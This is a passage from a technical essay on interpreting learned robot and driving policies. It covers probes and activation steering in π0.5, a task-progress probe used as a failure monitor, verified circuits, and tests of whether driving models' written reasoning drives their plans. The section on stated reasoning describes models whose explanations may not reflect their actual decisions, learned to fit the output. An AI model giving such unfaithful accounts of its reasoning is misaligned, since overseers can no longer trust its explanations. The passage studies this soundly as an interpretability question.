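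A second method uses the probe for the effects of actions and works backwards through the part of the network that turns activations into actions, to find the change in activations that would produce the desired movement. At 138 of 140 tested states, a stronger push always moved the quantity further in the intended direction. After a push towards the plate, the white mug was now typically 11.9 millimetres closer to it than after the opposite push. Repeated steering over 2.4 seconds also made the robot move nearer to a chosen mug or keep further away from it, while still pursuing its original task.

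This is good evidence that engineers can influence the policy by changing its internals. It is much weaker evidence that the policy uses a stored mug position, because the method would find a suitable change in the actions either way.

### What an edit should change

In these experiments, a network may be using a quantity even when editing it shifts the result in the "wrong" direction. Suppose an engineer adds one metre to the classical corridor robot's position estimate. The controller then uses a position one metre closer to the wall than the real one, so the robot stops a metre early. Raising the estimate lowers the robot's final position because the controller relies on that estimate.

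If a network uses its internal estimate of the distance to a wall, changing that estimate from 5 metres to 4 should produce the wheel speed that the network outputs when the wall really is 4 metres away. A test of use has to check for that speed and not just for any change in behaviour, because a large random change to the activations would also affect what the robot does.

In a Kalman filter, the code computes the gain from the same predicted variance that appears in the log, so that variance affects the robot's behaviour even if it is wrong. If an engineer overwrites the predicted variance of 4 in the earlier corridor example with a 1, the gain drops from 0.8 to 0.5, and a reading 2 metres ahead of the prediction moves the estimate by 1 metre instead of 1.6. The controller acts on the estimate, so the engineer can calculate beforehand how the robot's behaviour will change. A variance decoded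 from a network, however, could match the real errors perfectly and still have no effect on the wheel speed.

### Task progress in π0.5

In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) applied the stricter test to π0.5. They decoded *task progress*, the fraction of time remaining in a demonstration, which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. A linear probe at the start of the network's language model reached an R² of 0.95. They held out whole demonstrations, and a control with shuffled labels performed far worse.

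Time remaining in a successful demonstration differs slightly from progress on the instructed task. To separate the two, the team replaced the instruction "put the pear onto the plate" with one about an apple, while the camera images still showed the pear being moved. The probe's output hardly changed, so it apparently depended on the scene and not the instruction. The team then trained another probe at a later layer, labelling every such mismatch "no progress". This probe's output did change with the instruction, but its R² on ordinary demonstrations fell to 0.33. The "no progress" label was also a proxy, because nobody had measured true progress on the swapped task.

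The second probe detected a difference in the activations between matching and mismatched instructions, but that difference had little influence on where the simulated arm went. When the team changed the instruction, the arm still reached for the original fruit in all ten attempts. When they kept the instruction the same and swapped the positions of two fruits, the arm grasped the right one in only 3 of 18 attempts and otherwise reached for the old location.

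In the steering test, the team shifted the activations so that the decoded progress jumped ahead by 0.2, but the resulting actions didn't match those from the later point in the same demonstration. The jump had already vanished from the readings at the next layer. The test covered only one direction, one layer and one size of edit in five demonstrations, so π0.5 may still use progress in some other form. But the R² of 0.95 is not enough to conclude that the decoded number guides the arm.

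### Progress as an alarm

A quantity that the network doesn't use can still be useful to an engineer. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, October 2026) turns the probe's reading into a runtime monitor. Unlike the failure scores in the section on self-assessment, the monitor compares a named quantity, the fraction of the task remaining, with the fraction expected from the elapsed time. If a task normally takes 10 seconds, the fraction remaining after 8 seconds should be 0.2. If the probe reads 0.6, the robot is behind by 0.4. The monitor raises an alarm when this gap exceeds a threshold.

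The probe learned only from successful demonstrations. On 600 simulated attempts, half of them failures, the monitor's AUROC was 0.909, close to the 0.930 of a version of SAFE also trained on failed attempts. On tasks left out of training, the monitor scored 0.900 and SAFE scored 0.896. The monitor needs only 0.026 milliseconds per reading because π0.5 has already computed the activations. It works less well as an early warning. With false alarms limited to 5%, it had caught 19% of the failures halfway through the attempt and 64% by the end.

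A clock-only monitor is needed as a control. Failed attempts tend to run until the time limit, and the expected remaining time keeps falling, so the gap would grow even if the probe's output never changed. The published comparison has no such monitor. It does include probes on other networks with the same clock, which scored from 0.61 to 0.88, against 0.93 for π0.5 in that comparison, so the reading from the network clearly matters. The 0.88 came from the vision-language model on which π0.5 is built, before any robot training, so much of the signal may come from a good description of the scene.

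On a real Franka arm, Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how well the monitor separated moments after a failure from other moments. The AUROC was 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy and 0.87 for stacking blocks, but 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. They suggest that spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the activations much. Progress may also be the wrong quantity for this task, because an arm can spill beans without falling behind schedule. The team reports an overall AUROC of 0.78, while the six task scores average 0.72.

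When the probe was trained only on other tasks, its score on the coffee-bean task rose to 0.84. With 20 attempts per task, such large changes in score make it hard to tell which tasks the monitor works well on.

### Readings in unfamiliar conditions

The blind agents' maps came from houses that neither the agents nor the decoder had trained on, so the decoding worked on at least new floor plans. The evidence for VLAs is harder to interpret. In the earlier of the two progress studies, Bhardwaj and colleagues blurred, recoloured, covered or added noise to the camera images partway through an attempt. The decoded progress stalled, and a monitor based on it, which had not seen such images in training, detected the disturbed attempts with an AUROC of 0.960.

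A reading that breaks down can still be useful for triggering an alarm, but an engineer can't use it to find out how far the robot has got. The stall could mean that the arm was stuck, or that the arm carried on but the probe no longer worked on blurred images. To distinguish the two, someone would have to measure the true progress after the disturbance and compare it with the reading.

Explanations of a network's inner workings can fail when the input changes slightly. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched small vision networks for *circuits*, small parts of a network that reproduce its output while the rest is held at fixed values. They first found circuits using the standard method of checking sample inputs. They then used a verifier to test whether each circuit still matched the network on every slightly altered version of those inputs. Only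 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits did, depending on the dataset.

When the team used the verifier during the search, all the resulting circuits passed, and they were only slightly larger. But the search took between 3 and 50 minutes on average instead of less than a second. Engineers could apply the same idea to a linear probe, because the probe is one more layer whose output a verifier can bound over a set of images. These proofs would have the same limits as other proofs about camera networks.

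### Stated reasoning

Some driving and robot models also generate reasoning text, for example "pedestrian ahead, slow down", before they output a trajectory. This text is easy to read, but it is a separate output, and the trajectory can depend directly on the camera images. A correct sentence about a pedestrian therefore doesn't prove that the car slowed down because of her.

Engineers can test whether a model's written reasoning determines its output by deleting or editing the text. *More Than Meets the Eye?*, a 2025 study of driving models, removed the reasoning and found that planning scores changed only slightly. Removing the data on the car's own motion and its navigation instructions caused large drops. The written reasoning apparently did not determine the plans.

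Training can make a model's actions match its written reasoning more closely. For Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that NVIDIA published in 2025, engineers converted each planned trajectory into simple manoeuvres and rewarded the model when these matched its reasoning. NVIDIA reported a 37% improvement in consistency. The text therefore predicts the car's actions better, but it may still not influence the plan. The model could choose to brake for some other reason and learn to write a sentence that fits. To find out, an engineer would have to replace "pedestrian ahead" with "road clear" and see whether the planned braking changes. A car that brakes anyway might be safer, but its explanation would then be a poor guide to its decision.

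### How readable classical pipelines are

A defender of learned stacks can object that this comparison overstates how easy classical software is to interpret. A real pipeline contains hundreds of thresholds and weights that engineers tuned until the robot behaved well. Nobody can derive why a similarity threshold is 0.7 and not 0.8, and an engineer who reads it learns little about when it will fail. Even a number with a physical name can mislead. The noise values that Greenberg and colleagues trained for accuracy no longer measured the radar's noise, and the false heading variance in SLAM looks just like a correct one.

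The objection is correct that the log doesn't establish whether a match was right. An engineer can read in it that the robot matched a door at 10 metres, but not that it should have matched the one at 12. The log does record which door the software chose, how well each candidate fitted and which threshold the match passed, and the engineer can read in the code what the software did next. The engineer can also change the match, replay the recording and see the effect on the estimate. With a probe, the engineer needs new runs and controls to test even whether the network distinguishes the two doors, and also a steering experiment to test whether it acts on the difference.

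A classical pipeline loses this advantage wherever it contains a trained network. In the Tempe crash, investigators could trace the hand-written rule that discarded the pedestrian's past positions, but no one can tell from a log of labels why her label kept changing. To find out, an engineer would have to examine the classifier's activations, with the same probes and the same doubts as for a VLA.
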